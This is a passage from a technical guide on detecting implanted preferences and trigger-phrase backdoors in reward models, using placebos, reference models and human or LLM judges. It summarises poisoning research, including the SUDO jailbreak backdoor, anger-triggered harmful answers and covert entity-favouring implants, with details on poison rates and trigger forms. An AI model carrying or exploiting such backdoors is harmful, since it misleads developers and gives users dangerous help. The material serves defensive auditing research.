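Suppose an auditor finds that naming Brightwell raises a suspect reward model's scores by half a standard deviation. To interpret this result, the auditor needs to know how an untampered reward model would score the same pairs. The reward difference an untampered model shows for an edit is its natural sensitivity to that edit. If untampered models also add half a standard deviation for any company name, the suspect model's increase is normal. If they subtract half a standard deviation, the suspect model differs from them by a full standard deviation.

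Reward models with no known tampering raise or lower their scores in response to many irrelevant edits. Zero is therefore an unreliable baseline, even for an edit that hardly changes the quality of a response, such as a company name in advice about kettles. If an edit raises scores from ordinary models, a zero baseline produces false alarms. If it lowers them, an implanted preference may only cancel the drop, and a zero baseline will miss it.

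### What ordinary reward models react to

Wang and colleagues searched for accidental biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B), which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They began with seven formatting edits, including bold text, lists and emojis. On 512 varied prompts, the model rewarded only bold text, but on how-to requests it rewarded lists. These preferences are defensible, since a list, for example, can make instructions easier to follow.

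On questions about politics, an untampered reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words instead of one. The search program found this by chance when it began trying variations on a typo in one sampled response. In early batches of at most 32 prompts, minor typos changed the score by −0.40, repeated words by −0.76, extra spacing by +0.91 and triple spaces by +0.41. The researchers then tested triple spaces on their other topics, with 240 pairs for each, and scores rose on most of the conversational ones.

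The largest effect they describe in detail came from adding invented facts. The prompts asked about plausible events that never happened, and the rewriter added specific false details without changing whether the response refused or complied. This raised the score by an average of 2.52 (±0.51), which under the Bradley–Terry formula is a 93% chance that the edited response beats the original. An auditor who suspected someone had trained the model to reward fabrication would have found strong apparent evidence for it.

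Other reward models have similar quirks. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the same Skywork model, for accidental biases. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to a wrong answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model otherwise got right, the models preferred the user's answer on 24% to 63% of them.

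The direction of an effect can also differ between models. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured padded solutions to school mathematics problems, while several newer ones penalised them. Reward models therefore have no single natural sensitivity to length that an auditor could look up.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tried 28 edits that should not change the ranking of two responses, such as adding spaces around punctuation or simulating typing errors. They usually edited both responses in a preference pair and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one. The accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Some edits were adversarial, but accuracy also fell with natural ones such as paraphrasing.

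Some reward models are less sensitive to such edits. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports tests of two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Rephrasing, lengthening, shortening and reordering changed their scores by at most 0.04 on average. Altering the numbers lowered one model's scores by 0.85 and the other's by 0.45. Zero would have been a reasonable baseline for these models on the first four edits, but only measurement could have established that.

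### How accidental preferences arise

Ordinary preference data contains patterns that work much like those an attacker would plant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines 2,500 preference pairs from a public collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses was structured as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

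Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which patterns reward models pick up. They trained a small reward model 25 times on random subsets of a public dataset, and did this for two datasets. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five. For each pair, they calculated

memorisation = E[P(correct) | pair in training data] − E[P(correct) | pair held out],

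where P(correct) is the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice. If this averages 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.40 without it, memorisation is 0.55. The reward model has then mostly learned that particular pair, and its general rules point the other way.

The researchers annotated each response with 84 features, added facts about how the data was collected, and tested which of these predicted memorisation. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model wrote the response. In the other dataset, Community, the reward models did unusually badly on unseen pairs from less-educated users, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. In both datasets, the reward models relied on length and compliance when judging unfamiliar pairs, and had to memorise cases where people preferred a short answer or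 a refusal. These are associations, and the researchers did not edit responses to test what changes a score.

The finding about model identity is a problem for anyone who uses a language model to write matched pairs. Rewriting may make a response sound more like the model that rewrote it, which could raise or lower its reward. Fein and colleagues found a related effect by measuring how much more probable a response was under one language model than under others. Across ten language models, the correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but for some it reached 0.2 to 0.4.

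### Placebo edits on the same model

An auditor who has made placebo versions of the responses can subtract the average reward difference for the placebo from that for the candidate attribute. If naming Brightwell adds 0.50 standard deviations to the reward and naming Larkfield adds 0.45, only 0.05 is specific to Brightwell.

With 19 well-matched comparison names instead of one, the auditor can also see where Brightwell ranks among the 20. If the reward model had no systematic preference among the names, Brightwell would rank first by chance one time in 20.

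Wu and colleagues' edits can serve as placebos for suspected phrases and odd formatting. They include appending a randomly generated Twitter handle, repeating "and true is true" five times, and putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Zang and colleagues append a meaningless username to the prompt. Wu and colleagues note that quotation marks could fairly lower a response's score for style, so they edited both responses and looked at the ranking. In an audit only one version gets the edit, so a placebo that damages the text more than the candidate attribute does will make the attribute look favoured.

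The Skywork results show that a poorly chosen placebo can badly mislead an auditor. Suppose an auditor suspects that someone trained Skywork-V2-8B to favor triple spaces, and uses minor typos as the placebo because both are small typographical flaws. In the early figures from Wang and colleagues, triple spaces raise the score by 0.41 points and minor typos lower it by 0.40, a difference of 0.81 points. That is nearly double the effect of triple spaces alone, which nobody is known to have implanted. Double spaces would be a closer match, but if the model also favors those, the auditor may wrongly conclude that it has no unusual preference for spacing.

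When a language model makes the edit by rewriting the response, the same model should write the placebo version, so that both versions carry its style. But a placebo cannot show whether a preference for an attribute was implanted or came from ordinary training. If the suspect model favours a famous company more than any comparison name, that may be because the company appeared in many good answers in untampered training data.

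### Reference models on the same pairs

To find out whether ordinary reward models share a preference, the auditor can score the same pairs with a reference model, a reward model believed to be untampered. For a reward model M and attribute A, the standardised effect is

D_M(A) = average of [R_M(x, y with A) − R_M(x, y without A)] / s_M,

where s_M is the standard deviation of M's scores for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The second difference between the two models is then

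D_suspect(A) − D_reference(A).

In the earlier kettle example, the two models' raw differences were 0.8 and 0.02 points, but their standardised effects were 0.5 and 1.0. If the first model is the suspect, the second difference is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the suspect favours the name less than the reference does. Subtracting the raw differences would give +0.78 and the opposite conclusion.

Some reward models react more strongly than others to company names of every kind. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the placebo effect within each model before comparing the models. Suppose Brightwell adds 0.50 to the score in the suspect and 0.20 in the reference, while Larkfield, the placebo, adds 0.45 and 0.18. The simple second difference for Brightwell is 0.30, but after subtracting the placebo it is (0.50 − 0.45) − (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.03. The suspect gives higher scores to responses with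 company names in general, with almost nothing extra for Brightwell.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" repeatedly or a poor one that did not mention it. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of the resulting preference pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word, although nobody had altered a label.

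To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write two similar answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, one of which used "AI" often. They scored the answers with the suspect model, four outside reward models, and three others trained on the tainted data. The table gives their raw differences and win rates, along with standardised effects and second differences calculated from their published averages.

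| Reward model | Raw difference | Standard deviation | Standardised effect | Suspect minus this model | Win rate with "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | +0.61 | 1.68 | +0.36 | – | 76.9% |
| Skywork-V2-8B (outside) | −4.52 | 9.39 | −0.48 | +0.84 | 24.2% |
| QRM (outside) | −0.36 | 0.68 | −0.53 | +0.89 | 30.3% |
| URM (outside) | −1.57 | 2.43 | −0.65 | +1.01 | 12.9% |
| SARM (outside) | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.75 | +1.11 | 13.8% |
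| RRM (tainted data) | +0.27 | 1.75 | +0.15 | +0.21 | 62.6% |
| InfoRM (tainted data) | +0.60 | 1.20 | +0.50 | −0.14 | 87.0% |
| WARM (tainted data) | +0.64 | 0.97 | +0.66 | −0.30 | 96.8% |

The standard deviations are for answers to all prompts pooled together, so these effects are probably smaller than they would be if measured against the spread within each prompt. SARM's value is very approximate because its scores are tiny and the published figures have only two decimal places.

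All four outside models penalise the word "AI", presumably because forcing it into an answer usually makes the answer worse. The suspect model's preference for the word is 0.36 standard deviations measured against zero, but between 0.84 and 1.11 measured against the outside models. Using zero as the baseline could have missed a weaker implant completely. The outside models' average effect is −0.60, so an implant worth 0.4 would have left the suspect at about −0.2, which would have looked like a penalty.

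Using several reference models also shows the auditor roughly how much ordinary models differ. Here the outside models' effects span 0.27 standard deviations, and the suspect model's effect is about three times that distance from the nearest of them. If it had been just outside their range, the case for tampering would be much weaker.

Even closely related reward models can disagree without any tampering. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had the same training pipeline but different underlying language models. They sided with a user's wrong suggestion on 24%, 31% and 43% of questions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some preferences to the underlying language model. The most informative reference would therefore have the same underlying model as the suspect but different preference data. Subtracting its reactions to the edits from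 the suspect's removes inherited preferences and leaves those that came from the preference data, which is what an attacker is most likely to have tampered with.

### When the reference has the same implant

The reference method fails in the bottom three rows of the table. If the auditor had used WARM as the only reference, not knowing that its developers had trained it on the tainted data, the second difference would be −0.30, and the auditor would conclude that the suspect rewards "AI" less than a normal reward model does. Using the average of all three tainted models as the reference gives −0.07. The subtraction removes the evidence of the implant because the suspect and the reference models all have it.

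All three models gave higher scores to the answers with "AI", even though their designs are meant to stop reward models from learning irrelevant features. InfoRM is designed to discard information unrelated to human preference, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds new pairs that mix responses from different prompts.

Public reward models could easily share an implanted preference. The four in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* all learned from the same public collection of preference data, although they range from 2 to 27 billion parameters and come from two families of language models, Gemma and Llama. If someone had poisoned that collection, agreement between the four would not have shown that they were untampered. A small amount of poison may be enough. When Hahm and colleagues mixed 5% tainted pairs into an ordinary public dataset, best-of-N selection amplified the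 word about as much as it had with fully tainted data.

Changing the underlying language model doesn't solve this problem. Hahm and colleagues also trained reward models from two clean language models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, using the tainted pairs. Reinforcement learning with these reward models still raised the share of responses that used "AI", from 10.0% to 21.4% with one and from 11.0% to 15.0% with the other.

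An auditor should therefore choose reference models by their training data, and treat a model with undisclosed data as weak evidence. A reward model released before a suspicious dataset existed is a safer choice, even if it is less accurate. It also helps to look at each reference model separately before averaging. In the table, four models have negative effects and three have positive ones, which is a reason to check what training data the three have in common.

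An auditor with access to the training data could adapt a design from Verhoeven and colleagues, who split the data by user and trained 25 reward models, leaving each user's preference pairs out of five of them. If one account had supplied all the poisoned pairs, five of the models would never have seen them, and comparing those five with the other 20 on the matched pairs would reveal the implant without any outside reference. The method would not work if the attacker had used many accounts, because nearly every subset would contain some poisoned pairs. Training 25 models also takes a lot of compute, though Verhoeven and colleagues limited this by using a language model with only one billion parameters.

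### Human judgements of the pairs

Human judgments of the pairs don't depend on any preference dataset, so they can expose a preference that the suspect and its references share. The most useful comparison comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of accidental bias. The researchers took 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Following RATE, GPT-4o rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it. Four reward models and three language models judged the pairs, and three people voted on each pair.

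Overall, the models favoured the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases and differed from the human majority in about 40%. Reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to even but far above the human rate of 20.9%, so they greatly overvalued jargon. They chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often.

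Reward models can favor a trait about as often as people do and still disagree with them on particular pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. An auditor should therefore report both the gap between the two rates and the share of pairs on which the model and the majority differ.

Human votes are also noisy. The researchers measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. For length, agreement was 71.9% across 89 usable pairs, so only 14 votes were unanimous. Much of the disagreement between models and people on length must therefore involve pairs on which people were divided. With so few pairs, the human win rate of 33.7% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. This was enough to show a 26-point gap, but detecting a 5-point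 gap would take many more pairs.

A preference that people do not share may be undesirable, but it isn't necessarily implanted. All four reward models in the study departed from human judgement without any known tampering. *RewardExplainer* uses a stricter test for bias, in which the reward model must react to both adding and removing the feature, and its preference must differ from people's. This removes explanations that merely sound plausible, but an accidental preference can still pass. Comparison with human judgements can also miss an implant if the attacker chose a preference that people share, such as one for a warm tone or tidy lists.

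### A strong language model as judge

Collecting votes for every candidate attribute is slow, so researchers often ask a strong language model which response in each pair is better. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and counted an attribute as a bias only if its average reward difference was positive and Claude preferred it in fewer than half of the pairs. The invented details raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 2.52 points, but Claude preferred them in only 15.6% of comparisons. In an early batch, it preferred triple spaces in 3% of comparisons.

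Disagreement between the reward model and the judge is good evidence that a reward is undeserved, but weak evidence of tampering. Wang and colleagues' search produced 17 candidate biases for a final test on new prompts. To pass, a bias needed a significant result from both the reward model and the judge, with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten passed, in a reward model that nobody is known to have tampered with. An auditor who treated such disagreement as proof of tampering would have reported ten implanted biases in this model.

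Judges also have their own biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, language models preferred the more flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If a reward model had an implanted preference for flattery, these judges would probably favor the same responses, so the auditor would miss it. For tone, length and vagueness, it helps to compare the judge's choices with human votes on a sample of pairs first. For triple spaces or a forced keyword, most strong judges are probably reliable enough.

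Hahm and colleagues checked whether their judge, GPT-4.1, favoured the word "AI" before attributing that preference to the reward model. GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the word in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content. An auditor misled by the three tainted reference models could have found the mistake with the same test. GPT-4.1's rankings had also trained the suspect model to favour the word, because the answers containing "AI" in the training data were usually better. A judge that doesn't favour a word in matched pairs can therefore still produce labels that implant a preference for it.

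## Probing for a trigger phrase

A trigger is a word or phrase that switches an implanted preference on. A trigger in the response raises the reward of answers that contain it, so an auditor can measure its effect with one reward difference. A trigger in the prompt changes which answers the reward model favours, but it may also raise or lower every score for that prompt. The auditor therefore needs four scores, from two responses each scored with and without the trigger.

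### Triggers in the response

To test for a trigger phrase in the response, the auditor adds the phrase with an exact edit. Like other edits, this can change the score a great deal even when the reward model hasn't been tampered with.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, studied this as an accidental bias. They trained reward models on public preference data to compare two answers together and score how much better one is. When given two copies of the same answer, one with "I am a woman." added at the start, a model trained on legal questions from Reddit preferred the edited copy in 98.8% of cases. A copy beginning "I am a man." also beat the unedited answer in 93.0% of cases, but lost to the "I am a woman." copy in 90.5%.

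An auditor who suspected an implanted preference for "I am a woman." would have found a near-perfect win rate, and the obvious placebo would not have accounted for it. Reward models trained on other Reddit forums shared the preference, but those trained on Anthropic's data, in which machines wrote the answers, preferred no added sentence. If the auditor had used one of these as a reference model, the Reddit model would have falsely appeared to have been tampered with.

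The phrase must go into only one of the two responses. When Kumar and colleagues put the same sentence about gender before both the better and the worse response, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. When they put "I am a woman." before only the worse response, accuracy fell 18 points from 79%.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested appended phrases on four reward models. The researchers took pairs that a model had ordered correctly, added a warning such as "this response may be harmful" to the better response, and added an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five such combinations per pair and counted a reversal if any of them made the model prefer the worse response. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, these phrases reversed 36.0% of pairs for Skywork-V2-8B and 76.0% for Beaver-7B, neither of which is known to contain an implant. They reversed only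 26.6% for the one model that researchers had poisoned. That model's trigger belongs in the prompt, so edits to the responses never activated it.

### Triggers in the prompt

Let x be a prompt, t the suspected trigger, and a and b two responses. The second difference is

[R(x+t, a) − R(x+t, b)] − [R(x, a) − R(x, b)],

where x+t is the prompt with the trigger added. Each bracket compares two responses to the same prompt, so any amount that the trigger adds to both scores cancels.

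Suppose the user asks how to break into a house, and response a refuses while response b gives instructions. The reward model scores them 2.0 and −1.0 without the trigger, and 0.5 and 1.5 with it. The gap goes from 3.0 to −1.0, so the second difference is −4.0. If the trigger had instead lowered both scores by 1.5, they would be 0.5 and −2.5, the gap would still be 3.0, and the second difference would be 0. The refusal's score falls from 2.0 to 0.5 in both cases, so an auditor who scored only the refusal couldn't distinguish the two cases.

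The two cases affect training very differently. Under the idealised formula with β = 1, a gap of 3.0 multiplies the ratio of the refusal's probability to the instructions' probability by about 20, and a gap of −1.0 multiplies it by about 0.37. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the gap, so the factor stays at about 20.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model with no known tampering. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, and kept about 1,700 pairs in which the difference should not affect the answer. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, kept only those with no racial or gendered words that would need changing, and scored each one under both versions of the prompt. The same response scored 0.243 points higher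 on average when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, and 0.236 points higher for a man than for a woman.

The researchers then separated the responses by the prompt that had produced them.

| Prompt change | Gain for responses written for the white or male prompt | Gain for responses written for the black or female prompt | Constant shift | Bonus for matching the prompt |
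|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Female to male | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The constant shift is the average of the two gains. It has no effect on GRPO training, which subtracts the mean score for each prompt. The bonus is half the difference between the two gains. Subtracting the mean does not remove it, because it changes how responses to the same prompt compare with each other. If a is a response written for the white prompt and b is one written for the black prompt, the average second difference is 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178, which is twice the bonus. An auditor who reported only the change in individual scores would have emphasised the 0.243, nearly all of which is irrelevant to this kind of training.

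Such small bonuses can matter. When Demir and colleagues trained a language model against this reward model with ordinary GRPO, its answers to the two versions of a prompt grew further apart. The reward model also came to favour the answers written for each group when scoring them under that group's prompt.

The second difference can reveal a trigger only if a and b differ in whatever the trigger makes the reward model favour. If the trigger makes the model favour harmful answers, the auditor needs one harmless and one harmful answer. If it makes the model favour Brightwell, the auditor needs two answers that differ only in whether they name Brightwell. Naming Brightwell might add 0.1 points under the plain prompt and 2.1 with the trigger, so the second difference would be 2.0.

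The auditor must also assign a and b consistently, for example by always labeling the harmless answer a. If the assignment is random, second differences of −4.0 and +4.0 will average to zero even when the trigger reverses every pair.

### The SUDO experiments

The standard example of a prompt trigger comes from Rando and Tramèr's poisoning experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They imagined an annotator who writes harmful requests ending in the word SUDO and labels the more harmful answer as better. To simulate this, they added SUDO to a share of the prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and swapped the labels on those pairs. They trained reward models from two sizes of Llama 2 and tested them on about 2,200 other pairs, with and without the trigger. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked the same way as the original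 annotators.

| Poisoned share of data | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The poisoned models do about as well as the clean ones without the trigger, but when it is present, 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%) are enough to push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The top row is the essential control because it shows that SUDO had almost no net effect on a clean model, although the word could have broken some correct orderings and fixed equally many wrong ones.

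Rando and Tramèr also plotted each pair's gap with the trigger against its gap without it. For clean models, the two gaps rose together. As more data was poisoned, the relationship turned negative, and the pairs with the largest gaps without the trigger tended to reverse most strongly. If a trigger exactly reverses a gap of m, the second difference is −2m, so a pair with a gap of 3 gives −6 and a pair with a gap of 0.2 gives only −0.4. Pairs with large gaps are therefore the most informative for this kind of trigger.

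The same plot can help an auditor avoid a false alarm. An odd word in the prompt might simply halve every gap between a reward model's scores. A gap of 3.0 would become 1.5, for a second difference of −1.5, but no pair would change order. GRPO would undo the change, because it divides by the spread of scores, which would also have halved. On the plot, the points would still rise, but less steeply, whereas a falling line shows that the trigger reverses the order.

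*Preference Instability in Reward Models* later tested the 7B model trained on 10% poisoned data. Among pairs the model had ordered correctly, adding SUDO reversed 1,580 (92.5%) of those from Anthropic's data and 96.9% of those from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Rando and Tramèr had poisoned only data about harmlessness, so the trigger's effect spread well beyond that subject.

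The test starts with correctly ordered pairs, so it can only count reversals from right to wrong. We can estimate reversals from wrong to right using the accuracy figures in the table. If 7.5% of the model's correct orderings stayed correct with the trigger, they make up about 5.5% of all pairs. The model ordered 27.2% of pairs correctly with the trigger, so it must have originally ordered the other 22% or so wrongly. SUDO must therefore have corrected more than four-fifths of the model's mistakes. Because the trigger reverses the model's own preferences, right or wrong, an auditor looking for this kind of implant should include every pair and let a be the response that the model scores higher without the trigger.

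With this ordering, any edit that shrinks the gaps or scrambles them a little will give a negative average second difference, so the auditor has to compare the trigger with placebos. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports no such comparison for its trigger test. It ran SUDO only on the poisoned model and tried no other word.

Planting a trigger in a reward model is easier than passing it on to a language model. In most of Rando and Tramèr's experiments, a language model trained with the reward model gave harmful answers to prompts ending in SUDO only once about 5% of the data was poisoned. A probe of the reward model can therefore find a trigger too weak to show in the language model, but finding one doesn't prove that the language model has learned it.

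The attack also worked with six other strings, including a single dollar sign, five question marks, a meaningless mix of letters and digits, and a phrase describing the intended behaviour, so an auditor can't rule out a string because it is short or looks innocent. The choice of test prompts seems to matter less. When a reward model was poisoned only on conversations about murder, at a rate of 5%, adding the trigger still lowered its accuracy on the general test set to 29.2%.

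### Near-variants of a fixed trigger

An auditor may know roughly what a trigger looks like but not its exact spelling. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested how exact the string has to be. They trained language models, not reward models, to write a fixed hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then replaced the trigger with random selections of its tokens, 100 for each length.

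In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger produced the hostile sentence about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama 3.1 8B models often produced it once the prompt contained at least three of the trigger's tokens. Phi-4-mini was more selective. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or training method, so an auditor can't predict how close to the trigger a guess has to be.

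*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers hidden in five poisoned language models. One trigger was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", and a contestant submitted it without the exclamation mark. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average score was −7.33 with the incomplete trigger, −7.52 with the full trigger and 1.77 with no trigger.

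If reward models behave similarly, an auditor should test versions of a suspected string that change its capitalization or punctuation, or drop one token. If the second difference is largest for one exact string and shrinks as the auditor changes more of it, that string is probably close to what the attacker planted. A large effect from a single string is weaker evidence. For one of the five models, another team used an automated search to find a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced more harmful answers.

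### Placebo triggers

Some of any trigger's effect may come from the presence of a strange string. The contest organisers also tried five random strings on each language model. On average, these lowered the reward by 0.2 to 3.3 points, depending on the model, whereas the planted triggers lowered it by 7.6 to 14.9. In the model most sensitive to random strings, they lowered the average reward from 2.78 to −0.50. These figures describe answers from poisoned language models, so they don't measure the size of the effect in a reward model.

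A placebo trigger should resemble the suspected one in form and go in the same place in the prompt. The table suggests some.

| Suspected trigger | Placebo triggers | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO, a Unix command for acting as administrator | ECHO or GREP, which are also Unix commands, and ordinary words such as LAMP | An isolated word in capitals, with or without a link to computing |
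| A meaningless string | Random strings with the same mix of letters, digits and symbols | Strangeness and length |
| Five question marks | Five exclamation marks or five full stops | Repeated punctuation |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | "TeaContainsCaffeine." | A statement written without spaces |

Near-variants such as "SUDI" or "sudo" make poor placebos because they might partly activate the trigger, and subtracting their effect would then remove some of the evidence. The placebo in the last row ends with a full stop because a single punctuation mark could be the part of the trigger that the model learned.

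The auditor should calculate the second difference for each placebo on the same prompts and responses. If SUDO gives an average of −4.0 and twenty placebos range from −0.6 to 0.2, SUDO clearly stands out. If the placebos range from −4.5 to −1.0, SUDO falls within their range and the reward model is merely fragile.

Placebos work less well when the trigger has a relevant meaning. A phrase telling the assistant to be harmful might change the ranking even in an untampered model, because the model could read the phrase as part of the user's request, and a meaningless string doesn't control for that. The best comparison is the same phrase on a reference model, along with instructions of similar length that ask for something else, such as a formal tone.

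### Triggers that are not a fixed string

An attacker can also tie a preference to an emotion or a meaning. In *GREAT*'s poisoning experiments, the trigger is anger, and the attack targets only violent requests. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 4,700 angry sentences for training and 560 for testing. They added some of the training sentences to violent prompts and labelled the harmful answers as better.

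When 10% of its training data was poisoned using 2,000 different angry sentences, a Llama 3.1 8B model evidently learned to respond to anger in general. It gave harmful answers to 86.1% of violent requests that came with an angry sentence from its training, 85.6% of those with a new angry sentence, and 86.9% of those with a new one on an unfamiliar topic.

The planted link with anger accounts for only part of this. When the researchers poisoned the same model with SUDO instead, new angry sentences still drew harmful answers 51.2% of the time, so the angry training sentences account for roughly 34 percentage points. Most of the experiments trained the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, a smaller Llama model gave harmful answers 74.5% of the time for familiar sentences and 75.4% for new ones. The researchers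 judged the language models' answers but did not report the reward model's scores, so the size of the second difference is unknown.

To look for a trigger of this kind, an auditor needs a family of paraphrases. *GREAT* used a practical way to build one, varying the complaint's topic, dialect, swearing, intensity and tone, and whether it read like a tweet, an email or a phone call. An auditor could write 30 angry sentences this way, average the second difference over all response pairs for each sentence, and compare the averages. If nearly all are strongly negative, the reward model is probably responding to anger. If only one is, the trigger is more likely to be a particular word in that sentence.

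The two patterns did differ in the language models. When the researchers used a single angry sentence as the trigger, the Llama 3.1 8B model gave harmful answers 79.8% of the time with that sentence and 53.3% with others. An auditor who tried only a few angry sentences would probably have missed the trigger.

When the trigger is emotional, such as an angry complaint, the same complaint in calm words or a joyful sentence of similar length is a better placebo than a random string. Some sensitivity to anger is reasonable in a reward model, because a patient answer may serve an angry user better than a breezy one. The two responses should therefore have a similar tone and differ in whether they give harmful help.

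The auditor must also include the kind of request the attacker targeted. Adding angry sentences to questions about kettles would not reveal this implant, and adding them to requests for help with tax fraud might not either. Testing both violent and non-violent harmful requests shows whether the trigger depends on the subject. Suppose anger changes the gap between the harmless and the harmful answer by −2.5 points on violent requests and −0.4 on tax fraud, while calm complaints, the placebo, change it by −0.3 on both. Subtracting the placebo leaves −2.2 for violent requests and −0.1 for tax fraud, so the reward model favours harmful answers mainly when anger and violence occur together. An average over equal numbers of both kinds of request would be −1.15, which would hide the dependence on violence and understate the effect on violent requests.

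## Probing for a favoured entity and for sentiment

An attacker can make a reward model favour a company without using a trigger. An auditor might test for this by adding "Brightwell makes excellent tablets" to a response and checking whether the score rises. Because the sentence contains both a name and a compliment, a rise could come from a preference for any mention of Brightwell, for positive tone in general, or for praise of Brightwell in particular. A language model trained on these scores could learn to name Brightwell even while insulting it if the preference is for mentions, or to compliment every company if it is for positive tone. It would learn to advertise Brightwell only if the preference is for praise of that company.

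### Four versions of one response

The auditor can separate these preferences by writing four versions of the response. Two of them praise or criticise the target, which is the suspected company, and two say the same things about a control company. With Larkfield as the control, the added sentences could be "Brightwell makes excellent tablets", "Brightwell makes poor tablets" and the same pair about Larkfield. The auditor then calculates

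(target praised − target criticised) − (control praised − control criticised).

A general preference for positive tone adds the same amount to both brackets, so it cancels out in the subtraction. A preference for any mention of Brightwell raises both Brightwell scores equally, so it cancels out inside their bracket. The result is the extra reward for praise over criticism when the company is Brightwell.

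The table gives invented scores for a response that scored 1.2 before the auditor added a sentence. Each implant is worth 2 points.

| Implanted preference | Brightwell praised | Brightwell criticised | Larkfield praised | Larkfield criticised | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| For any mention of Brightwell | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| For positive tone | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
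| For praise of Brightwell | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Against criticism of Brightwell | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Praising Brightwell raises the score from 1.2 to 3.5 in three of these reward models, so that edit alone does not distinguish them. The contrast identifies the one that favours praise of Brightwell, with a value of (3.5 − 1.0) − (1.5 − 1.0) = 2.0. However, the contrast is also 2.0 for the reward model that only penalises criticism. Comparing each version with the original response separates these two, because praise scores 3.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. If the attacker wanted the company criticised, the contrast would be negative.

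A contrast of zero doesn't show that the reward model has no implant, since an implant that favours any mention also gives zero. The auditor should therefore report two more figures from the same scores. The average score for Brightwell minus the average for Larkfield measures the effect of naming the company, and is 2.0 for the implant that favours any mention. The average score for praise minus the average for criticism measures the effect of tone, and is 2.5 for the implant that favours positive tone. Both figures are harder to interpret when the contrast is large. For example, they are 1.0 and 1.5 for the implant that favours only praise of Brightwell, although that model gives no bonus for a bare mention.

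Sometimes the company has to appear in the prompt as well. If a user asks whether Brightwell tablets are any good, a response about Larkfield doesn't answer the question, so the auditor must change the name in the prompt too. The contrast is still valid because each bracket compares two responses to the same prompt, but comparing the two companies' average scores is not.

*ToxScreen* (2026) includes an implant of this kind in language models. The attacker trains the model to be negative about one named person whenever that person comes up, with neutral answers about other people as a comparison. The attack contains no unusual string for a defender to find, and *ToxScreen* describes it as the stealthiest in the benchmark. *ToxScreen* counts an attack as successful only when the answer discusses the target, so a model that has become negative about everything does not qualify.

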